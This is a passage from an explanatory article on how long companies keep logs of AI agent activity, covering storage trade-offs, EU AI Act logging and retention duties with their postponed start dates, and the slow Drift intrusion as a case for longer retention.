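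A hash can confirm that a ticket is the one the model read, but it can't restore a deleted ticket. The company therefore has to decide how long to keep the full text. If it deletes the text after 30 days, it can't repeat the 02:14 test in the third month. If it keeps the text for years, a single theft exposes years of customers' data. Agents with long-term memory make early deletion harder, because Shah and Kathrotia want the company to keep the source of each saved note for as long as the agent keeps the note.

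When an agent operates a computer through its screen, an investigator may need the original screenshots, which can take up gigabytes in a long run and may show personal information unrelated to the task.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that only looks up support tickets would usually not count as high-risk. The main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use.

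The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The 02:14 entry might contain too little to help anyone identify a risk, but a provider of another kind of high-risk system could probably comply without recording the delegation chain or the text that prompted a call.

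Companies that use a high-risk system must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Providers have a matching duty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a customer may depend on its vendor for a record of what the agent did. Data protection law can override the six-month minimum.

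Six months of logs may not be enough to investigate a slow attack. In the Drift case, the first intrusion came in March 2025, about five months before the thefts from customers. A company that kept its logs for six months would have started losing the March entries in September, within weeks of the thefts.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

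The official text on EUR-Lex exempts high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date from the duties, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep any data the Office needs to check compliance, which could include logs they would otherwise delete.

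Rules elsewhere are less developed. Otsuka and colleagues compared five jurisdictions in April 2026 and found no federal law on AI identity in the United States and no country with a settled system of liability for autonomous agents. Even a complete record of the 02:14 read, including the ticket, the account manager and the assistant, would not determine who has to compensate the customers.
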